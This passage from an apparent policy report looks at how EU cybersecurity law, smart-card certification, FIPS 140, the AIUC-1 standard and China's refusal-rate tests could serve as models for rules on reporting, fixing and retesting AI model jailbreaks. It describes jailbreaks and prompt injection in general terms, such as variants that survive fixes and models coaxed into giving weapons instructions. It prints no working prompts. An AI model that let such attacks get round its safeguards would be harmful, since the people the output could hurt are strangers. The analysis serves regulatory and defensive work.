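| Notification | 72 hours | The same moment | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the maker and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days | A fix or other mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix, and any information about the attacker |

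If the maker becomes aware of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a fix is ready on day 40, the final report is due by day 54. If the maker never produces a fix or any other mitigation, the 14-day deadline for the final report never starts. The authorities can ask for an interim report, but the maker's only obligation to repair the flaw is the general duty to act "without delay".

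The reporting period starts when the maker has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone has exploited the flaw, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, so an unconfirmed rumor would not be enough. Orrick notes that the Commission's guidance takes its approach from existing EU rules on reporting data breaches.

The maker files its reports on a single online platform. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the platform sends them to ENISA and to the national computer security teams of the countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, a national team can withhold the details from its counterparts, such as when the maker is about to release a fix. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. Similar deadlines cover severe security incidents, such as an attacker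 inserting malicious code into the maker's update system, but the final report is then due within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not a fix exists.

Under Article 17, reporting alone does not increase the maker's liability, which removes one reason not to report. A regulator may still penalize the conduct that the report reveals. Developers who worry that a written record of a jailbreak could help someone sue them would want at least this much protection.

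### Fines, start dates and the first months of reporting

A maker that breaches either part of the annex, or misses the reporting deadlines, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. National authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when setting a fine. They can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

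The reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on the market. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027, and will apply to products placed on the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. In the meantime, a maker has to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours, but the Act doesn't yet require the maker to fix it.

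*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the platform was running by September 14. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, it opened without a field for when the maker became aware of an exploited flaw. Two of the three deadlines depend on that time, so a regulator couldn't tell from the form whether a report was late. A jailbreak reporting form should record when the developer received the report, when it confirmed the jailbreak, and when it first found evidence of misuse.

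Official evidence on how well the system works may not appear until September 2028, the deadline for both ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications and the Commission's assessment of the platform. Anyone who copies the 24-hour deadline before then will have little evidence of how often makers meet it.

A regulator can also act against a product that complies with the Act. Under Article 57, a national authority must order the maker to take appropriate measures if the authority evaluates the product and finds that it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers people's health or safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest. The measures must be proportionate to the risk and can include a recall. The Commission then decides whether they were justified.

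Such a power would be useful against jailbreaks, because a model can become dangerous without its developer doing anything wrong. The power also comes with safeguards that were missing when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. The Act defines a significant cybersecurity risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. Amazon's finding, as publicly described, would hardly have met that definition.

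### Is an online AI model a covered product?

Whether the Act covers a model depends partly on how people access it. Under the Commission's guidance, software is a product if users obtain it and run it on their side, but not if it runs remotely and they only access it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard contrasts an app installed on a phone, which is a product, with a web application.

The Act treats remote computing as part of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the maker developed the remote software or is responsible for its development. An explanatory paragraph in the Act gives the example of a mobile app that needs access to a database or programming interface provided by its maker. By the same logic, a developer's phone app for a chatbot would bring the model behind it within the Act, but the chatbot would be outside the Act when someone uses it in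 a browser, even if the model and the jailbreak were the same.

It is less clear how the Act applies when one company builds another company's model into its own product. The law firm CMS considers any business that does this, and sells the product under its own name, to be a manufacturer under the Act. CMS sees little legal difference between downloading an open model and connecting to a commercial one over the internet. However, the Act's explanatory text excludes cloud services that someone else designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. On that narrower reading, the business must secure its own product and the connection to the model, but the model stays outside the Act.

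The difference matters for jailbreaks because usually only the model's developer can repair the model. If CMS is right, a small company that sells a customer service bot could be responsible for a weakness that it can neither inspect nor fix. It could still filter requests, switch to another model or turn the feature off. On the narrower reading, the company would not be responsible for the weakness, but the Act might not require anyone to repair the model.

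| How people get the model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| On a website only | Probably not |
| Through the developer's own installed app | Probably, as part of the app |
| Inside another company's product | The product, yes; the model is open to dispute |
| As a paid download | Probably |
| As free open-source software that nobody monetizes | Generally not |

The exemption in the last row applies to many of the models that are hardest to repair after release, but not to all free models. Orrick reports that the Act can still cover free software if its maker uses it to make money from other products or services. A developer that gives away one model to attract customers for its paid services might be covered.

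The Commission's guidance on the Act appeared in the EU's official journal on November 17 (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). It is not binding, but regulators are expected to follow it (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

If the Act covers a model, its duties to handle vulnerabilities may also apply to jailbreaks. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak seems to fit this definition, since the safeguards are part of the product and the attacker exploits a weakness in them. The Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, and that definition includes threats to people other than the system's users.

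The Act's explanatory text also gives some support for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. It says that makers of high-risk AI systems should consider attempts by unauthorized outsiders to change a system's "use, behaviour or performance", and it lists adversarial attacks among the vulnerabilities specific to AI. Jailbreaks change how a model behaves and are commonly described as adversarial attacks.

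But the detailed requirements in Part I suggest the opposite. They mostly protect data, access and how the product works, usually for the benefit of the user, who in a jailbreak is the attacker. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon has stolen no data and damaged no system, however dangerous the answer is. The passage on adversarial attacks concerns only high-risk AI systems and "unauthorised third parties", and a jailbreaker may well be a paying customer.

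Prompt injection fits the Act much better. In the cases CMS describes, it makes the product leak data or misuse its tools, harming the product's user as an ordinary security flaw would. A jailbreak that made an AI agent attack its owner's network would be covered for the same reason.

The reporting duty is narrower still. It applies when the maker establishes that a malicious actor used a flaw and that this caused a "security breach" affecting users or other people. If a criminal jailbroke a model to obtain working malware and then used it to break into a hospital's network, a lawyer could argue that the jailbreak caused the breach. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon would not cause a security breach. The Act also exempts flaws found through good-faith testing, so Amazon's researchers could have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards without triggering a mandatory report.

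So the Act most plausibly covers a jailbreak that turns an installed AI product against its user's own systems, and least plausibly one that produces weapons instructions in a browser. According to Orrick, the Commission may issue later guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules on incident reports. A legislature that wants to cover weapons jailbreaks would do better to write a separate rule than to rely on a court to read the word "vulnerability" broadly.

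### A jailbreak rule based on the Act

Most of the Act's clauses have a workable counterpart for jailbreaks, though several need changes.

| Clause in the Act | Possible rule for jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerability at sale | No known jailbreak above a set severity level on the release date |
| Regular tests, updated for new threats | Regular attacks by independent testers, using techniques discovered since the last test |
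| Remedy flaws without delay | Contain a severe jailbreak within days, then pass a retest by a deadline that depends on severity |
| Free security updates, with a way to opt out | Free updates for all users, with no way to opt out |
| Publish information about fixed flaws | Publish the severity, affected models and repair time, but not the working prompts |
| Disclosure policy and contact point | A reporting channel run by people, with a dated receipt for every report |
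| Early warning 24 hours after learning of exploitation | The same, plus a duty to search for exploitation |
| New assessment only after a substantial modification | A short retest after each patch, and a full assessment when the model gains new capabilities |

**When is a jailbreak "known"?** The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions, but it doesn't define when a vulnerability counts as known. A developer could count as knowing about a jailbreak technique once its own staff or testers have found it, an outsider has sent enough detail to reproduce it, or it has been listed in a shared register, such as one the proposed clearinghouse might keep.

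A developer shouldn't be able to claim it didn't know about a jailbreak because it ignored the report. The Act requires makers to correct a faulty product if they have "reason to believe" that something is wrong, and to provide a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. If a jailbreak rule included both provisions, SpaceXAI's deadline would have started running when Barton-Cooper's email about chemical weapons arrived, and the automated reply would not have been enough.

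The clause also needs the severity level, because banning the sale of any model with a known jailbreak would in practice ban the sale of frontier models. On the day Fable 5 went on sale, for example, Anthropic's own system card described AISI's successful attacks on it. A lawmaker could set the level at CJS-3, the second-highest on the scale Anthropic drafted, if someone other than the developer checks the rating.

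The Act's deadlines for reporting an attack start when the maker becomes aware that someone has exploited a vulnerability. Makers of ordinary software often learn this from customers whose systems have been broken into. The victim of a jailbreak is usually a stranger who doesn't know whether the attacker used a model, or which one. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is therefore the only one likely to find the evidence, and a developer that never searched its records might never have to report anything.

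A jailbreak rule should therefore require developers to search past conversations for misuse. A developer could have 72 hours after confirming a severe jailbreak to report the result, even if it finds nothing. If it doesn't keep those conversations, it should have to say so, because missing records aren't evidence that nobody misused the model. For downloaded models, evidence of misuse has to come from other sources. The Act already lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national computer security team, which must promptly tell the maker if attackers are exploiting it.

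Intent is also hard to judge from a conversation. A request for a working exploit may come from a criminal, a company's security staff or a researcher hoping for a bounty. One solution is to presume exploitation if an account outside any registered testing program used the technique to obtain seriously harmful output. This would produce some false alarms, which is tolerable if the only immediate result is a confidential report, but the presumption would be a poor basis for a fine.

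Only a retest can show that a jailbreak fix works, so the rule has to specify what result counts as "remedied." The obvious requirement is that the reported technique and a fixed number of new variants all fail when scored by the same judge as before, and that the model's refusal rate on harmless requests stays close to its earlier level.

Attackers may still find a variant that works after a clean retest. If testers write 60 independent variants and none works, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of similar variants that still work. At 5%, an attacker who tries 14 of them has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of finding one that works. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 variants. Testing that many may be reasonable for the most severe jailbreaks but excessive for the rest.

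The requirement for a final report also needs to change. Under the Act, the report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. Temporarily limiting a feature to verified users is a mitigating measure, so the report could be due months before the permanent fix. A jailbreak rule could accept a first report on the temporary measure and require another after the developer passes the retest.

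Under the Act, a substantially modified product counts as new, and its maker may have to assess it again. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with Part I or alters its intended purpose. According to the explanatory text, a security update that only lowers the risk normally doesn't qualify. This rule is sensible because makers would hesitate to release patches if every patch required a new assessment.

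It would apply most easily to a separate classifier, which the developer can update without changing the model. Retraining the model is harder to categorize. CMS regards fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a strong sign of a substantial modification, but a developer might fine-tune a model only to make it refuse dangerous requests more often. The purpose of the update would then suggest a minor change, even though the method suggests a substantial modification.

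The Commission's guidance lets a maker skip repeat tests on parts of a product that a modification doesn't affect, according to Orrick. With conventional software, engineers can often identify those parts. With a language model, training that fixes one vulnerability can change behavior in areas that seem unrelated, so the developer can't safely assume the old results still hold. A short retest across all the main areas of misuse would catch the most serious unexpected changes without a full assessment. An update that makes the model better at hacking or biology should trigger a full assessment, even if its safeguards stay the same. The Act takes a similar approach to updates that raise the level of risk.

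### When a fix leaves variants open

The Act's duty to remedy a flaw assumes that the maker can fix it completely. A conventional flaw is often a specific coding mistake, such as a missing password check, and correcting it removes the flaw from every updated copy. Software patches can also be incomplete, but incomplete fixes are common with jailbreaks. Tests in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that some variants of an attack still worked after developers had blocked others.

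A jailbreak rule therefore has to specify whether a working variant counts as a new flaw or the old one. If every variant counts as new, the developer gets a new deadline each time. It could block each variant on time and still sell a model that attackers can break in any given week. If every variant counts as the old flaw, the developer may never finish remedying it, and the rule would require something no developer has yet achieved.

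A compromise would be to group variants into families, according to the weakness they exploit and the kind of harmful output they unlock. A variant that beats a fix which had passed its retest would start a new deadline, unless the retest should have caught it. After a set number of successful variants from the same family, the developer would have to do more than patch, for example by redesigning the safeguard or restricting the affected feature. The Commission's guidance has a comparable principle for products in general. Orrick reports that the maker may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available measures can't deal adequately with a risk.

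Publishing details of a fix is also riskier for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. The Act lets a maker delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch, on the assumption that the details are much less useful to attackers by then. But a description of a blocked jailbreak may help someone build a working variant even after every user has the update. Other developers still need the details, because the same technique may work on their models. A rule could require the developer to share them confidentially with competitors and testers, and to publish only the severity, the affected models and the time the repair took.

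The owner of a vulnerable router is a potential victim, so they have good reason to install a patch. But the person who would have to update a downloaded AI model may be the attacker, who can keep the old version. The Act even requires makers to let users turn off automatic updates. The duty to fix jailbreaks therefore works far better for models that run on the developer's servers. Rules for downloadable models have to rely mainly on what the developer must do before release.

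## Security certificates that expire: Common Criteria and AI certification

The Cyber Resilience Act relies mainly on the manufacturer to deal with new attacks. Security certification schemes also involve an independent laboratory, put an end date on its findings and set rules for how a new attack affects a certificate. The EU's scheme, the EUCC, covers products such as smart cards, passport chips and payment terminals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out its rules, which have applied since February 2025 and build on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security.

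### Grading resistance by the attacker's effort

The applicant first lists the product's security claims in a document called a security target. The applicant can write the claims itself or adopt a standard set for its type of product. Manufacturers can't assess their own products, so a laboratory checks that the security functions work and then tries to break them. A certification body reviews the laboratory's findings before it issues a certificate.

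The laboratory looks for vulnerabilities at one of five levels. Levels 1 and 2 lead to a certificate marked "substantial", and levels 3 to 5 to one marked "high". The higher the level, the stronger the attacker the product has to withstand. Version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, which laboratories may use until the end of 2027, measures an attack by what the attacker needs and gives points for each item. Here is an invented attack, scored when specialists first discover it and again after someone has published instructions:

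| What the attacker needs | At discovery | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Experts from several fields: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 24 | 9 |

At levels 1 and 2, a product must resist every attack that scores below 10. The threshold rises to 14 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 25 at level 5. A product certified at level 4 still complies when the specialists discover this attack, because the attack scores 24. After publication the attack scores below 10, so the product no longer meets even level 1.

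A certificate could state that a model resists a skilled attacker for a week, for example. This would suit jailbreaks better than a rule that any successful attack ends the certificate, because no current model could satisfy that rule. A jailbreak that took a team of experts two months to find would not invalidate the certificate unless someone posted it online, where other attackers could quickly copy it.

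### What happens when an attack appears mid-term

An EUCC certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. During that time, the holder has to watch for reports of vulnerabilities, and the certification body monitors the products it has certified. National authorities check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. If they drew the minimum at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years (1 − 0.96^5), but in practice they choose by risk.

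Suppose a researcher reports a new attack on a certified product 20 months into its term.

1. The holder records the report and analyzes the impact. Where applicable, it calculates how much effort the attack takes and compares that with the certified level.
2. If the attack probably affects the product's conformity, the holder sends a report to the certification body or the national authority. The report covers the risk, how close the attack is to being usable, and whether a fix is possible.
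3. If only an attacker stronger than the certified level could exploit the flaw, the flaw is "residual". The certificate stands, and the holder keeps watching in case circumstances change.
4. If the flaw is not residual but the holder can fix it, the holder proposes a remedy. The certification body then reviews the certificate and can ask the laboratory to test again. It may suspend the certificate in the meantime.
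5. If the flaw is not residual and the holder can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The regulation sets firm periods for some of these steps and leaves others open:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Impact analysis | "Appropriate" to how exploitable and critical the flaw is |
| Report to the certification body or authority | Without undue delay |
| Reporting or submitting a patch under a pre-approved process | 5 working days |
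| Remedying a breach of the holder's own duties | Up to 30 days |
| Suspension | Up to 42 days, or 1 year in total if the authority extends it |

The 30-day limit applies when the certificate holder neglects its duties, for example by ignoring a report. It is not a deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. A separate 30-day limit, for proposing a remedy when a product doesn't conform, expressly excludes vulnerabilities. A holder working on a difficult repair therefore has no fixed deadline.

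During a suspension, the certificate holder has to stop promoting the product as certified and tell buyers the reason for the suspension. But people who already own the product can keep using it. For an AI model, losing a certificate would therefore stop attackers only if the law also required a certificate to keep the model online.

### Patches and retests

Certificate holders may sell a product as certified only if it is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated, so every patch makes it uncertain whether the certificate still applies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme last December, distinguishes minor changes from major ones, which may weaken the certificate's assurance. Major changes require re-evaluation, and the amendment's explanatory text gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example.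 Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, a security update that only lowers risk normally needs no new assessment.

The European Commission reasons that even a narrow bug fix can have unpredictable effects on security. The effects of retraining a language model are even harder to predict. Eurosmart, which represents the smart-card industry, had asked for a wider definition of a major change, covering any significant change that affects assurance, for better or worse. The final definition mentions only adverse effects, which is hard to reconcile with treating a security fix as major.

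Users would remain exposed if every fix had to wait for a laboratory, so the scheme lets the laboratory assess the manufacturer's patching process during the original certification. If the manufacturer later confirms a vulnerability with critical effects, it can release the patch while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. A less serious flaw that needs a major change has to go through the ordinary review, so it may take longer to repair than a critical one.

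AI developers would need something like this pre-approved process because they change their safeguards often. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times around AISI's test in April. A certificate tied to one exact configuration would have been out of date after the first update.

### How an unchanged smart card can fail

Smart cards have their own guide for scoring attacks, which is kept current by JHAS, a working group of evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and manufacturers. Members share new attacks, agree on how much effort each one takes, and add them to a confidential catalog. Evaluators then try the relevant attacks on the next card they assess.

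The scoring guide is one of the scheme's "state-of-the-art documents", which laboratories must follow. The 2025 amendment replaced version 1.2 of the guide with version 2, and any reassessment that started on or after December 29, 2025 must use version 2. A card that passed under version 1.2 can therefore fail under version 2 with the same chip and software. Evaluations already under way could finish under version 1.2, so that the rules didn't change partway through.

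In a reassessment, the laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses the results that still hold and concentrates on what the new threats affect, especially the search for vulnerabilities. If the card passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the card fails, the body withdraws the certificate, though it may issue another with a different scope.

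However, a new entry in the catalog doesn't automatically send every certified card back to the laboratory. The certificate holder can request a reassessment to reconfirm that the card resists current attacks, or because the certificate expires within nine months. The certification body can also start a review for "justified reasons". If neither acts, a vulnerable card may stay certified until its certificate expires.

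Jailbreak testers could keep a similar catalog and print its version number on each certificate, so that buyers would know which attacks the model had faced. They would have to update it much faster, within days of a serious discovery, and changing a legal annex each time would be too slow. Secrecy would also be harder to keep. Attacking a smart card can take expensive equipment and physical samples, which limits how many people do it, whereas 4,508 people attacked AI models in Gray Swan's November competition.

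### FIPS 140 and the historical list

The United States has a gentler way to end a certificate. When federal agencies use encryption to protect sensitive data, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, called a cryptographic module, must be validated under a standard called FIPS 140. NIST, which runs the validation program with Canada's cybersecurity center, normally lists a module as active for five years and then moves it to a "historical" list. Agencies shouldn't buy a historical module for a new system, but they may keep one they already use if they assess the risk and accept it. In more serious cases, NIST can revoke the validation, and agencies must then stop relying on the module.

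NIST can also end a module's active status early when the technical rules change. Its timetable set September 21, 2026 as the last active day for every module validated under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, including modules whose five years were not yet up.

Historical status works because the agency that keeps the old module also bears much of the risk, and can judge whether its system needs better protection. With a jailbreak, the user may be the one attacking, and may harm a stranger. Closing a vulnerable model to new customers would leave every existing account able to misuse it. A historical list would make more sense for AI agents whose failures mainly hurt the company that deploys them, for example by leaking its data.

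### AIUC-1: quarterly tests for AI agents

AI certificates already exist, though none of those described here gives a legal right to sell a model. Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, lasts three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. It covers the company's procedures, not how a particular model behaves under attack.

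AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents such as customer service bots that can issue refunds, is closer to a jailbreak test. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also sells insurance for such agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

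An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that sells customer service agents. Getting certified takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The July 2026 text of the standard calls for adversarial testing, including attempted jailbreaks, at least quarterly. AIUC attached that text to its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

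The quarterly interval is much shorter than the EUCC's five years, but the requirements are weaker on the jailbreaks that worry governments most. They set no maximum attack success rate. The separate quarterly test for harmful outputs covers problems such as angry replies, offensive content, bias and deception. For cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, a company has to "implement or document guardrails", and neither requirement includes an outside test. A buyer therefore can't treat the certificate as evidence that an agent would refuse to help with a chemical weapon.

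The consequences of failure are also vague. A company should give each finding an owner and a repair deadline based on severity, but the company sets the deadline itself. No requirement ends the certificate after a bad result. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

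AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, while outside auditors check the company's controls. AIUC accredits these auditors, and the company seeking certification chooses among them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps the applicant fix gaps before the technical tests. After the tests and audit, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The same firm also writes the standard and offers insurance to the companies that pass.

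Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose ratings were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That argument depends on who pays the claims. If a partner insurer paid them and AIUC only earned a commission, the partner would have a stronger reason than AIUC to want strict tests, and AIUC would gain from selling more certificates and policies.

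AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The standards body BSI now offers the certification too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports an October partnership between AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association, which governs the widely used SOC 2 reports on companies' security controls. But more auditors won't remove the conflict of interest if AIUC still runs the attacks. For a legal certificate, a regulator should at least assign the tester and have someone other than the developer's chosen certifier pay the tester, perhaps from a common fee.

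### How often is often enough?

Whether three months is short enough depends on how quickly new attacks arrive. In 2025 and 2026, some jailbreak results were out of date within months, and Fable 5 went offline three days after launch. If serious new techniques appear at random, on average twice a year, the chance that none appears within T years is e^(−2T).

| Time between tests | Average wait from a new attack to the next test | Longest wait | Chance of no serious new technique between tests |
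|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 0.005% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 14% |
| 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks | 61% |

At this rate, the attacks used in testing will almost certainly be out of date before a five-year certificate expires. The same is true of the AI Act's certificates, which can last four or five years. Quarterly testing is much better, but an attacker could still have weeks to use a published jailbreak before the next test. That is too long for a severe jailbreak, given that US agencies get three days to deal with the worst software flaws.

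A rule could instead require a retest whenever a serious new technique appears, which may also be cheaper than quarterly testing. If a full test costs C, quarterly testing costs 4C a year. A retest aimed at one technique and its variants might cost 0.1C, so six a year would cost 0.6C, and it would take 40 to reach 4C. A retest can also be quick. FAR.AI, for example, ran 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 within a week. But the laboratory would need a contract and access to the model beforehand. If it had to start from scratch, as in a new AIUC-1 certification, the retest could take longer than waiting for the next quarterly test.

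A single technique may also work on many products, which would all need retesting at once. If 50 certified agents were vulnerable and a laboratory could test five a week, testing them all would take ten weeks. Scheduled tests spread the work more evenly. The EUCC has a useful rule for composite products, which depend on another certified product such as a chip. When a possible vulnerability affects a composite product, the holder of the underlying product's certificate must inform the holders of the dependent certificates. Many AI agents similarly depend on a few companies' models. A laboratory could retest the model first, then only those agents whose own safeguards might change the result.

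A more basic weakness of retesting on a trigger is that someone has to report the attack. Criminals who find a jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, so it may never trigger a retest. Scheduled testing can find such a jailbreak if skilled testers look for new weaknesses. The best arrangement is probably an expert search every three months, plus an urgent retest when someone reports a technique above a set severity.

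AIUC recommends something similar to banks and other financial institutions. It lists changes in the threat environment among the events that should lead to reassessment, and generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the institution can show what the change left unaffected. But it would let the institution using the AI decide whether to reassess. Under the EUCC, the certificate holder also does the first analysis of a new attack, and would rather call the flaw residual than risk losing the certificate. AI developers would face the same temptation. An independent body, such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, could more safely decide whether to retest once it had reproduced the attack.

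The urgent retest also needs a consequence for the certificate. A regulator could adopt the EUCC's 42-day suspension and tell customers that the certificate is suspended while the developer repairs the safeguard. The developer could keep the model online during the suspension if it blocked or restricted the affected feature, and would get the certificate back after passing the retest.

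## China's refusal-rate test with a question bank that must be refreshed

Under China's security standard for generative AI, a chatbot must refuse a fixed share of the test questions it should refuse, and providers should refresh those questions at least once a month. Smart-card laboratories similarly test against a catalog of attacks that grows between evaluations.

The first version was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't bind providers by itself, but it supports the filing that a provider needs to offer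 a chatbot to the public.

### Three question banks

The provider builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| What the test measures | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
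| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The 31 risks include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, discriminating, leaking trade secrets and giving unreliable medical information. Each provider writes its own guide for deciding whether an answer contains one of these risks, so two providers could score the same answer differently.

The 90% threshold is lenient, since a model can pass with prohibited content in 100 of 1,000 answers. The third test guards against overblocking, since a model that refused every question would score 100% on the second test.

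The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before further processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards shouldn't improve the result of the first test. This definition would be a problem for a jailbreak rule, because developers often fix jailbreaks by adding or retraining a classifier outside the model.

The two versions give these numbers different weight. In the 2024 document, the 95% and 5% limits were requirements, while the monthly refresh was a recommendation that couldn't affect the overall result. In the 2025 standard, the 90% limit is the only one of these numbers that the main text requires. The refusal limits, bank sizes and monthly refresh are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text still requires models to refuse questions obviously meant to obtain illegal content, but sets no refusal rate.

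### The filing before release

The binding law is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023 (English copy from AGORA, an archive of AI laws). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes public chatbots.

The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. For chatbots, regulators turned it into an approval before launch, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process:

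1. The provider tests its own service and submits a report, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
2. It gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
3. Officials, or companies working for them, put their own questions to the model. They don't publish these.
4. If the answers don't satisfy them, the provider retrains the model and tries again.

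One lawyer said a provider can't really fail, because it can keep adjusting the model, though some may be stuck doing this for a long time. The lawyers also said the procedures were changing constantly, so some details may now be out of date.

Regulators can ask for more than the standard does. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises providers to achieve a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The standard allows providers to hire an outside tester, but industry insiders said almost nobody did.

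By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that directly use a filed model had registered separately with local offices.

### After the service opens

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard sets an expiry date for filings. The provider itself has to repeat the assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the standard doesn't define "important". An assessor then checks that a record exists for each such update. The provider must also monitor and test regularly, and authorities can inspect the service. Bit Wise's sources said regulators and providers stay in contact after launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 133 new filings and one changed filing for September and October, but gave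 no figures on retests.

Several duties apply when users find a new way to obtain prohibited content. The standard requires the provider to monitor user inputs for attacks. Once the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires it to stop generating the content promptly, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If users are breaking the law, the provider must act against them, for example by warning them, limiting their access or cutting them off. It must also keep records. Under the standard's appendix, the provider should also update its question banks as security needs require.

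These duties start much earlier than the EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, because they apply once the provider discovers illegal content, and Article 14 sets no minimum severity. It also doesn't specify how many days the provider has to make the repair.

The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, where fixes are harder to deliver. The provider must promptly repair vulnerabilities it finds, for example by sending a patch, and must repeatedly remind users to update if they haven't done so for a long time.

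### A service that passes until the refresh

Suppose a chatbot's provider has a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model refuses 485 of them (97%), so a random sample of 300 would contain about 291 refusals. That is more than the 285 needed to reach 95%, and the service completes its filing.

A month later, the provider learns of a new way to disguise forbidden requests. It writes 100 questions of this kind and adds them to the bank. The model hasn't changed, but it refuses only 60% of the new questions. Its refusal rate across the whole bank is now (485 + 60) / 600, or 90.8%. In a sample of 300 questions, it would refuse about 272.

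The standard treats this result as a problem to correct, and the result does not in itself violate the law. An assessor who followed the appendix would mark the model's output safety as "non-compliant". The main text requires the provider to promptly address safety problems found through its monitoring and testing, and to improve the model through further training. Neither passage provides for a fine or a suspension.

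If the refresh had instead pushed the first test below 90%, the service would have failed to meet a requirement in the main text, which doesn't limit it to the day of filing. But the standard is only recommended, and penalties come from the Interim Measures and the laws they refer to. Where those laws don't cover a violation, authorities can issue a warning or order a correction by a set date, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Illegal answers that reached real users would be more likely to lead to such action than a poor test score, because Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

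The provider might also never find out that it had fallen below the limit, because the standard requires a new assessment when the model changes significantly but not when the question bank does. A provider could refresh its bank every month and wait until the next significant model update to run the full test.

### Who writes the questions

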